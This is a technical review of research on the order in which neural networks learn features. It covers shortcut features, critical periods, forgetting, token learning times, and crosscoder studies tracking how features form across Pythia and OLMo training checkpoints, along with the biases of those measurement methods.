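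*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that a popular training method for avoiding shortcuts helps mainly by weighting features better in the last layer, rather than by learning better features. Poor test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing. But according to *Freeze then Train* (2022), when the relevant feature is noisier than the shortcut, training can leave a pretrained network with worse features than it started with.

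In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured how long a shortcut delays a network in learning the relevant feature. In one of their tasks, the label was the parity of ten inputs, and the shortcut was the parity of four other inputs, which matched the label 90 percent of the time. The delay was generally longer when the shortcut was simpler or matched the label more often, and it increased steeply once the match rate passed a threshold. But even when the shortcut matched the label 99 percent of the time, the network eventually learned the relevant feature perfectly. It also kept the shortcut, mostly in a separate group of neurons.

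A shortcut that fails in 1 percent of examples leaves errors that only the relevant feature can correct. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) reached a compatible result for two-layer ReLU networks in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and that a stronger shortcut hinders learning of the relevant feature. When the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, the shortcut still dominates after as many examples as the network would need to learn the relevant feature without the shortcut. For weaker correlations, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns both.

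In the study of textures, networks relied on a few coarse patterns even though finer ones predicted the label better. Removing the coarse patterns from the training images let the networks learn the fine ones. That fits starvation, but the removal also frees any space the coarse patterns occupied.

### Changing the order of learning

Starvation occurs only when several features can predict the same output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed that overlap by giving each feature its own output. They trained a four-layer network on 32-bit inputs to output an easy feature, the value of one bit, and a hard feature, the parity of four other bits. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, and by the end of training it had perfect accuracy on both.

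They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more. Its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature.

To separate order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until it was fully learned, and only then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more. Part of the remaining gap comes from the measurement, which looks only for the final answer and misses the many different intermediate patterns a network can use to build parity. When they counted every pattern of the four relevant bits, the gap vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first but stayed large in networks that had learned both together. Order therefore had a lasting effect on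 how strongly the network represented a feature, even though accuracy was perfect either way.

Frequency had a similar effect. Features present in 10 percent of inputs explained less of the variation than equally difficult features present in half of them. Part of the difference arises because an on/off feature has a variance of 0.09 when it is present in 10 percent of inputs and 0.25 when it is present in 50 percent. If both features had directions of the same length, the rarer one would explain 36 percent as much variation.

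The hard feature accounted for only a small share of the variation, but the network had not dropped it. By shifting the activations along that feature's direction, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer for it without changing the answer for the easy feature. Flipping the answer took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one, so noise might damage the hard feature more easily. It was also easier to overlook, because the layer's top two principal components were enough to read the easy feature perfectly, while accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

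Networks sometimes represent late features more strongly than early ones. In one task, image networks with residual connections, which carry activations past some layers, learned colour first and shape last but represented shape much more strongly. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) reports correlations of 0.71 and 0.75 between the order in which a network learned its tasks and two measures of how many units each task used. That study did not vary the order, so differences between the tasks could explain both the order and the number of units used.

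Learning something late can even help. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to classify eight stimuli. Six followed a rule based on one feature, and two were exceptions that depended on the other features. Every network saw each stimulus equally often over 240 trials, but the order varied. Compared with a random mix, showing the exceptions mainly at the end raised accuracy on them by 7 percentage points, and showing them mainly at the start lowered it by 13.

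Much of this effect was due to recency. When Rubruck and colleagues repeated the training with 48 extra trials in the standard mix at the end, the harm from early exceptions disappeared, but a 4-point benefit from late exceptions remained. They attribute this benefit to the rising share of exceptions, which helps the network recover directions it had compressed while learning the rule.

Earlier learning could also hinder later learning. Networks first trained on a one-feature rule represented the stimuli in roughly one dimension, while those first trained on a two-feature rule used about three. Under the random mix, the one-feature group later reached 70.8 percent on the exceptions, compared with 73.8 percent for the two-feature group. The experiment had too few trials to show whether longer training would close that gap.

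### Critical periods

Kittens that have one eye covered early in life can permanently lose sight in it, while covering it later does much less damage. Biologists call this early window a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They first trained the networks on images blurred by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then on sharp images for 160 epochs (passes through the data), the same number of sharp epochs as the control network had.

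If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with an error rate up to three times the control's. Blurring the images for 40 epochs reduced accuracy most when it began around epoch 30, and little or not at all when it came late in training. The effect also appeared with Adam and with a constant learning rate, so neither SGD nor a decaying learning rate can fully explain it.

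Delay appears to be only part of the cause. Replacing the images with random noise postponed the learning of fine detail as long as blurring them did, but it did less harm. Blurred images let the network learn a solution based on coarse shapes, which seems to obstruct the later learning. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels early in training had almost no lasting effect.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced critical periods in a model simple enough to calculate. Two separate stacks of linear layers, A and B, process the same input, and the network adds their outputs. For a feature of strength σ, let a and b be the contributions of the two stacks. With two layers in each stack and balanced starting weights, they grow at the rates

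da/dt = 2a(σ − a − b)

db/dt = 2b(σ − a − b)

Both contributions grow at the same percentage rate, and both stop when their sum reaches σ, because no error is left to learn from. If each starts at 10⁻⁶, with σ = 1, and the experimenter briefly freezes B until A has grown tenfold, A ends up with ten times B's share. With three layers, the larger contribution also grows at a higher percentage rate, so the same head start gives A more than 100,000 times B's share.

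In a simulation with four layers per stack, freezing stack B for the first 150 epochs left stack A to learn every feature. Freezing B in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and freezing it late affected none. The combined output was correct in all three cases, so the order of learning determined where the network stored each feature but not whether the network learned it.

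Kleinman and colleagues also found a case where order affects accuracy. They trained a three-layer linear network to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table built from five underlying patterns, after first training it on a different table built from ten. With 2,000 entries visible, long training on the ten-pattern table permanently raised the error on the missing entries, but with 4,000 visible, the network found the five-pattern solution however long the earlier training had lasted. When few entries are visible, many completed tables fit them equally well, and the loss doesn't move the network away from the one that earlier training favoured. When more are visible, the incorrect tables no longer fit.

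### Features that arrive in sequence

The most direct way to make a network learn a feature late is to leave it out of the data at first. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) did this with artificial features that all had the same frequency. A fixed random network turned each set of features into a signal, and a second network, with a layer too narrow to give each feature its own dimension, learned to classify the signals. The second network learned a sequence of tasks, each with its own separate group of features. To limit forgetting, training mixed in stored examples from earlier tasks, a technique called replay.

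The researchers measured each feature by presenting it alone and recording the vector of activations in the narrow layer, which corresponds to the feature's column in the toy autoencoder. The vector's length is the feature's representation strength, and its overlap with the other features' vectors is its superposition strength.

New features mostly overlapped with existing ones. Superposition strength dipped when a new task began, then recovered and continued to rise. Weak earlier features with heavy overlap lost strength fastest, while strong ones tended to keep theirs even in directions shared with many other features. Features were most fragile soon after their introduction.

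The layer also had room for later groups, since each task's features initially spread over about as many directions as those of earlier tasks. Wasilewski and colleagues drew their conclusions about forgetting from a fitted equation whose terms varied between runs, although the main effects kept the same direction. They did not connect the loss of strength to a loss of accuracy. Because every feature had the same frequency, the study can't show how a rare feature learned late would fare against common ones.

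Without replay, early features can be the ones at risk. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analysed a model that computes each task's answer from a shared layer. If an old feature never appears in the new task, its direction receives no gradient and stays where it is, unless weight decay shrinks it. An old feature that still appears but no longer helps with the answer receives gradients, but none that protect it. In simulations, such features shrank and overlapped more with others, and adding layers worsened the damage.

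Masip and colleagues also trained an image transformer on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary fitted to several saved versions of a network at once. Features that mattered for earlier classes mostly faded, with little change in overlap. Ordinary training is closer to the replay experiment, since old features keep appearing in the data and still cause errors when the network represents them poorly.

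### What longer training can undo

More training can help the network learn a late feature only if the loss still slopes towards learning it. In the parity tasks of Qiu and colleagues, the examples where the shortcut failed maintained that slope, and the network recovered. The toy autoencoder's five-cornered solution has no slope towards its missing sixth feature, even though storing it would lower the loss. In the two-stack network, the loss is already as low as it can be, so further training can't lower it by moving a feature from A to B.

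Between these extremes, a feature may be recoverable in theory but not in practice. The starved feature in the two-feature example never stops improving, but far too slowly for longer training to help. For such a feature, "error already removed" and "training stopped first" describe the same situation, and only changing the competing feature would help in practice.

The result with blurred photographs is harder to explain. Training on sharp images lasted 160 epochs, long enough for an unimpaired network to converge, so too little training is unlikely to be the cause. Achille and colleagues conclude that no amount of further training would repair the damage, but 160 epochs cannot establish that. If the explanation is the same as for the incomplete tables, a larger set of sharp images should help more than extra passes through the same ones.

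None of these experiments isolates the effect of lateness on whether a feature gets its own direction. Doing so would require training a toy autoencoder on more features than it has dimensions. The features would be equally important and equally frequent, except that half would be missing from the data at first, and training would continue for a long time after they were added. If the late features were dropped or shared a direction more often than the others, weak signal could not be the reason.

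## The order seen in language models

In the toy models, the experimenter chose the features and set their frequencies. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers have to infer the order in which it learns them. They can track its predictions during training or compare its internal activations at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through.

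### Learning times of individual tokens

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang and colleagues measured learning times for tokens in a fixed set of test documents. They treated each position in a text separately, so the word "bank" in two sentences has two learning times. To the loss on each token they fitted an S-curve:

loss = ℓ₀ − Δ / (1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))

Here ℓ₀ is the starting loss, Δ is the total drop, λ is the steepness of the drop, and τ is the training step at which half the drop is complete, so τ matches this report's definition of learning time.

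In the main run, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, fell over a short stretch of training, and levelled off again. The median drop was about 0.8, which more than doubles the probability the model gives to the correct token. In examples from three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token fell at about the same point, so chance is not the main cause of the timing.

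The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later. When Wang and colleagues shifted the tokens' loss curves so that the drops lined up, the curves had nearly the same shape. They could then use this shape and the distribution of learning times to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell at each point in training. The total loss fell smoothly because the drops were spread across training, as in the linear theory with thousands of modes.

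The S-curve allows for only one drop in loss, so a token that the model learns in two stages still gets a single learning time. Predicting one token can also depend on several features. For a surname, these may include features for the grammar of the sentence, its topic and the person, and the fitted time mostly reflects whichever of them lowers the loss most.

Wang and colleagues trained more than 110 models. One set varied the amount of training data, and another varied model size up to 6 billion parameters, with each model trained on 10 billion tokens. Both sets showed similar S-curves, but the curves compare finished models, so their midpoints are amounts of data in the first set and compute per token in the second, not times during training.

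### Frequency, context and difficulty

In the 300-billion-token run, the model learned more frequent tokens earlier on average, with only small fluctuations in the trend. Tokens it could predict well from a few preceding words came first, and those that required more than 256 tokens of context came last. The model learned text from books, papers and general web pages before mathematics, and it learned code last. These properties overlap (a rare technical term may also require a long context), so the averages do not isolate the effect of frequency.

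Wang and colleagues used artificial arithmetic to separate difficulty from frequency. They trained a small transformer on expressions of ten lengths, with each length equally common in the data. It learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. The frequency of each length therefore cannot explain this order. However, a particular short expression still recurs more often than a particular long one, because there are fewer distinct short expressions.

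The researchers also changed the frequencies partway through training. Starting from saved checkpoints, they raised the share of training examples due to be learned next by 10 percentage points. The model then reached a target level of performance 2.3 times as fast when training resumed at step 100,000, and 5.6 times as fast when it resumed at step 300,000. The drops in loss came earlier but were no sharper. This is stronger evidence than the averages over real text, because the researchers changed the frequency themselves.

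A similar intervention on real text had a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to documents with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the loss on test documents fell 11 percent faster. Reweighting whole documents changes the mix of topics and styles in the training data as well as the frequency of any one feature, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of frequency.

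### Facts and judgements

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) defines when a model acquires a fact as the first checkpoint after which its preference for the correct answer stays above a fixed threshold. For three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the study predicted these times from counts of single tokens, token pairs and token triples in the training text. In the two smaller models, single-token counts mattered most at first, but pair and triple counts mattered most by the end.

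Predictions from the counts explained 78 to 79 percent of the variation in how the preferences developed for facts outside the fitted set. They were less accurate for acquisition time. On a logarithmic scale, their errors were between 0.77 and 0.96, compared with 1.04, 2.20 and 0.98 for the three models when the same time was guessed for every fact. They were therefore much better than a constant guess only for the second model.

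In a much larger study, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) found no relation between frequency and what they call onset. They examined 1,270 criteria for judging text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and counted how often the words in each criterion's name occur in Dolma, a large open collection of text. The correlation between frequency and onset was +0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.02 to +0.09. It would be negative if frequent concepts came first.

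However, Spangher and colleagues measured onset by general capability, not by time in training. They compared 14 finished models and defined a criterion's onset as the capability level at the midpoint of an S-curve fitted to how well the models applied it. The midpoint is hard to place for 884 of the criteria, because performance on them was still rising at the most capable model. Dolma is also only a stand-in for the models' actual training data.

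A concept's name can be much more or less common than the concept itself. The words "active" and "voice" are common, but most texts that contain them have nothing to do with grammar. A text can also have a surprise ending without using the word "surprise". Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their result is good evidence against predicting a concept's difficulty from how common its name is, but it does not contradict the effect of frequency on learning times.

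### Guessing by frequency before comparing

Frequency can also determine what a model answers before it has learned the task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choice from three quantities: how often each name had appeared in the training text so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values being compared. They measured each quantity's importance by how much the prediction worsened without it.

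The models had 163 million parameters and were trained on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of correct comparisons. The table shows the results for country area.

| Share of comparison sentences | Choice by frequency | Choice by position | Correct comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 0.01% | Peaks near step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts until the end | Never appears |
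| 0.1% | The same | Shorter phase | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | The same | No separate phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

A model that has learned only how common each token is will give the more common name a higher probability, whatever the question. This explains why choosing by frequency comes so early and why adding correct comparisons has no effect on it. When Chan and colleagues selected text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned to compare sooner. But this selection also changes the text's topics, so unequal frequencies may not account for the whole difference.

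Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the correct country was also the one mentioned more often. The new strategy had reduced the influence of the old one without removing it, much as networks in the shortcut experiments kept the shortcut after learning the relevant feature.

Chan and colleagues found the same sequence in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained only on ordinary text. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions in which the correct answer is the smaller value and the more common name is usually wrong, so the model was not simply using frequency as a rough guide to size. Later in training, the model skipped a phase on some tasks, but the phases that did appear mostly came in the same order.

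### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Predictions do not directly reveal the features behind them. To follow individual features, researchers use crosscoders, the shared dictionaries with which Masip and colleagues tracked forgetting. For each token in a text, a crosscoder calculates a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, most of them zero. It then reconstructs the activations at every checkpoint from that one list:

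activations at checkpoint c ≈ b(c) + f₁d₁(c) + f₂d₂(c) + …

Each checkpoint c has its own constant b(c) and directions dᵢ(c), but all checkpoints share the same strengths. Feature 1 therefore refers to the same pattern in the text throughout training, even if its direction changes. With a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, the features would be numbered differently, and researchers would have to match them afterwards.

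The length of dᵢ(c), called the decoder norm, measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. Training the crosscoder minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with fᵢ times the decoder norm. If the model does not yet represent a feature, a long dᵢ(c) would increase both, so training keeps it short. As the feature develops, its decoder norm grows. The decoder norm plays a role similar to column length in the toy autoencoder, but it comes from a fitted description of the model, not from the model's own weights.

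In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this interpretation with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a feature from the activations at one checkpoint. For the average feature, the correlation between the probe's error and the decoder norm was −0.87, so a feature tended to be easier to detect when its decoder norm was larger.

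### When features form

Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. Their dictionaries had up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger.

The features fell into two main groups. Some were already present in the randomly initialized network, weakened sharply and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training, and reached full strength at widely different times. Some grew abruptly and others gradually, so the sharp drops in token loss do not imply that every underlying feature appears suddenly.

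Before many features formed, the model learned which tokens and pairs of tokens were common. Its loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that used only those frequencies. Around step 1,000, most features rotated to directions nearly perpendicular to their old ones. They rotated more slowly afterwards, and most features persisted through more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. A feature's direction early in training therefore predicts its final direction poorly.

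Simple features tended to appear before complex ones. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features respond to a repeated token and help the model predict the token that followed it the first time. Induction depends on information about previous tokens, so this order fits the pattern in the experiments on dependency.

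The general relation between a feature's complexity and when it peaked was weaker. Ge and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the features' peak times, so complexity accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in those times.

The common starting point near step 1,000 can be consistent with the wide range of token learning times because the two studies measure different things. A feature can start growing at step 1,000 and reach half its final strength much later, and a token may need several features before its loss drops. Pythia's checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so features that seem to start together could also be hundreds of steps apart.

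### From word pieces to word classes

A crosscoder can also show which features the model uses for a particular task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. For each feature, they estimated how much setting its strength to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb, then calculated what share of the feature's total effect occurred at each of three checkpoints.

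In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50 percent (chance) to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then changed little. The table gives examples of features whose roles changed. These features come from dictionaries of 16,384 features fitted to a middle layer.

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
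| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Multi-word names and titles | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features mostly detect particular words or pieces of words, while the later ones detect broader classes. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so 1 billion tokens corresponds to roughly step 500 and 4 billion to roughly step 2,000. The first change in the table spans the point near step 1,000 where Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form. The second change happened while accuracy was nearly constant, so a flat performance curve is weak evidence that a model's features have stopped changing.

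Bayazit and colleagues found a similar trend in OLMo-1B between 2 billion and 3 trillion tokens. They also compared checkpoints of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. Many early features responded to a single language, while later ones more often responded to the same grammatical pattern in several languages. The most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped slightly less at 55 billion tokens than at 6 billion, then much more at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others.

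Language models learn to detect single word pieces before classes of words, although frequency alone would predict the opposite. A class occurs at least as often as any one of its members, so a detector for plural nouns should have a stronger signal than a detector for one particular plural. But a model can recognize a single word piece directly from the input, while detecting a class requires it to treat many different words alike. The linear theory predicts that networks learn broad distinctions first when those are the strongest modes in the data, but this order need not hold when the broad feature takes more computation to detect.

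These results describe the features a model uses for agreement, which may differ from the features it stores. The detector for "-ans" lost influence, but the model may still represent it for other purposes. The method also relies on an approximation of each feature's effect, a choice of checkpoints, and labels that people assigned after reading example texts.

### Stored but not yet expressed

A model may represent a piece of information before its predictions reflect it. At its last layer, the activations for the current position form a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. The output layer has a list of weights wᵥ for every possible next token v, and the token's score is the dot product h·wᵥ. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

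Δh·wᵥ + h·Δwᵥ + Δh·Δwᵥ

The first term comes from a change in the hidden state, the second from a change in the output layer, and the third from both changes together. Predictions alone are not enough to tell the three terms apart.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test for information in the hidden state and compared the results with the model's own choices. They call information available if a probe can detect it, and expressed if the model prefers the correct answer. In Pythia-6.9B, by step 512, a probe could detect almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

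Another experiment swapped output layers between checkpoints while keeping the hidden state fixed. In Pythia-1B, replacing the output layer from step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 4.5. For hidden states from step 512, the same replacement lowered the loss by only 0.15. The output layer therefore lagged behind the rest of the network but caught up quickly.

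Using an output layer from later in training does not always recover the information that a probe finds in the hidden states. For the hidden states at step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, the probe succeeded, but none of the output layers from intermediate checkpoints raised accuracy above chance. The probe is trained on the correct labels and can use any direction that separates them, while the output layer can use only the difference between its weights for the two verbs.

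To find out when the output layer changes, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its weights across 32 checkpoints. In all three Pythia models they studied, the layer changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, it changed most between 1 and 3 percent of the way through, but that peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

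During roughly the same period, the output layer came to group words by meaning. He and colleagues tested 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, in Pythia-160M. The median accuracy of their classifiers rose from chance (50 percent) at the start of training to 87 percent at the end, and every category was detectable by step 1,000.

He and colleagues then trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the output layer. With each fourfold increase in that rate, the median feature of the output layer peaked at an earlier checkpoint, from step 128 to 64 to 32. The gap between available and expressed information also closed sooner, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06. Each condition was run only once, but the result suggests that a training setting can change when a capability appears without improving the finished model much.

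Delays caused by the output layer are most serious for learning times in the first few percent of training. Once the Pythia output layers had reorganized, the hidden states from each checkpoint worked best with the output layer from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one. Such delays are therefore unlikely to explain why some tokens are learned near the end of a long run. The crosscoder results of Ge and colleagues come from middle layers and do not pass through the output layer. The output layer could still affect when their features form, because gradients pass through it on their way back to the middle layers.

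Even measurements of a model's internals may not identify a single time at which it learns a concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They measured how closely the directions that represent each concept aligned with the directions to which the loss is most sensitive. This alignment generally first peaked at or before the point where a probe's ability to detect the concept was rising fastest. For some concepts, the alignment stayed high or peaked again later, even though the probe's performance usually just kept improving. One S-curve per concept may therefore miss later changes in how the model represents it.

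### Why dictionaries miss rare and late features

A crosscoder is itself a small network with limited room, and frequency affects it in much the same way as the networks it describes. Suppose that giving a feature its own dictionary entry lowers the reconstruction error by g each time the feature is present, but adds a sparsity penalty of s. If the feature is present in a fraction p of the tokens, the average benefit is

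p × (g − s)

The crosscoder has a fixed number of entries, so it does best to keep the features for which this product is largest. If the features are otherwise alike, it keeps the common ones and leaves out the rare ones, even if the language model represents those rare features.

The crosscoder is also trained on far less text than the language model was. Ge and colleagues trained theirs on 800 million tokens. A feature present in one token in a million, like the names of minor public figures, occurs about 800 times in that text, compared with nearly 300,000 times during Pythia's training. With batches of 2,048 tokens, such a feature appears about once every 490 batches. Bayazit and colleagues used half as much text and a dictionary one-sixth the size of Ge and colleagues' largest, so their crosscoders are likely to miss even more of the rare features.

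Enlarging the dictionary is a partial test of whether a feature is missing because the dictionary is limited. If an entry for the feature appears in a larger dictionary fitted to the same activations, the smaller dictionary had missed it. Ge and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better while using fewer features at a time. But the extra entries may not represent missing features, because a larger dictionary can also split a feature that the smaller one already had. Ge and colleagues saw a few such splits among highly active features, with entries that pointed in similar directions and responded to slightly different patterns.

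Crosscoders used to study training are also biased against late features. The reconstruction error is summed over checkpoints, so representing a feature reduces the error only at checkpoints where the feature exists. Ge and colleagues chose 20 of their 32 checkpoints from before step 10,000 to capture early changes in detail. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and persists is present at 21 checkpoints, whereas one that appears just after step 100,000 is present at about four. If the two features are equally common and equally strong when present, and every checkpoint has equal weight, representing the late one reduces the total error by about a fifth as much.

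These two biases would make rare, late features seem absent even if the model had learned all of them. They also affect claims about how many features form at each stage. The large group that begins near step 1,000 may partly reflect which features the crosscoder was most likely to include. Using more checkpoints from late in training would test this.

Reconstruction error can suggest that a dictionary is missing features, but not which ones. The dictionaries that He and colleagues fitted to output layers explained 81 to 92 percent of the variation in the weights. The rest may contain rare features, noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot describe. Even a high percentage is not strong evidence that a dictionary is complete, because a feature present in one token in a million contributes almost nothing to the total variation.

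### Dropped and shared features in real models

When a crosscoder finds a feature late in training and a probe or an intervention confirms it, the model has not dropped that feature. A model can therefore store a feature that forms late. The induction features in Pythia, for example, appeared after most other features and contributed to the model's predictions.

Whether late features have to share directions is harder to determine. The layer that Ge and colleagues studied in Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions. They measured 98,304 features, whose total dimensionality was about 70 percent of 768, so the average feature has a dimensionality of about 0.005. At most 768 features could have a dedicated direction, so nearly all of them overlap with others.

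This arithmetic depends on the size of the dictionary, however. Any dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions must contain overlapping directions, so the overlap is evidence that the model uses superposition only if the entries correspond to features that the model actually distinguishes. In that case, both early and late features normally overlap with others, and the relevant comparison is how much interference affects each group.

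The total dimensionality in both Pythia models fell and then rose around the time most features began to form. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model compressed the features from its random starting state to make room for new ones. The total does not show whether later features received less space than earlier ones. Testing that would require comparing individual features that have similar frequencies but were learned at different times. The frequencies must be similar because common features take up more dimensions in toy autoencoders, regardless of the order of learning.

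The evidence for dropped features is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues found some tokens whose loss never fell during their main run. The model may have lacked the capacity for the necessary feature, or training may have ended before the model learned it. Some tokens are also unpredictable, such as the first name of a character who has just entered a story, so no feature could lower their loss much.

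The entity comparisons in OLMo-2 come closer to a test, because the models differ in size. For country area, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare correctly. The 13-billion-parameter model began to do so after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Chan and colleagues attribute the smaller models' failure to a lack of capacity, which fits these results. But the larger of the two successful models also learned sooner, so the two that failed may instead have needed more training. They might also have stored the countries' areas without learning to compare them.

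Probing for the areas directly could distinguish some of these possibilities, but a linear probe can miss a shared feature, as in the toy autoencoders. It can also succeed by detecting a related quantity, such as how often the country appears in the training text. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between that frequency and area on a logarithmic scale, so the test would have to include small countries that are mentioned often and large ones that are mentioned rarely.
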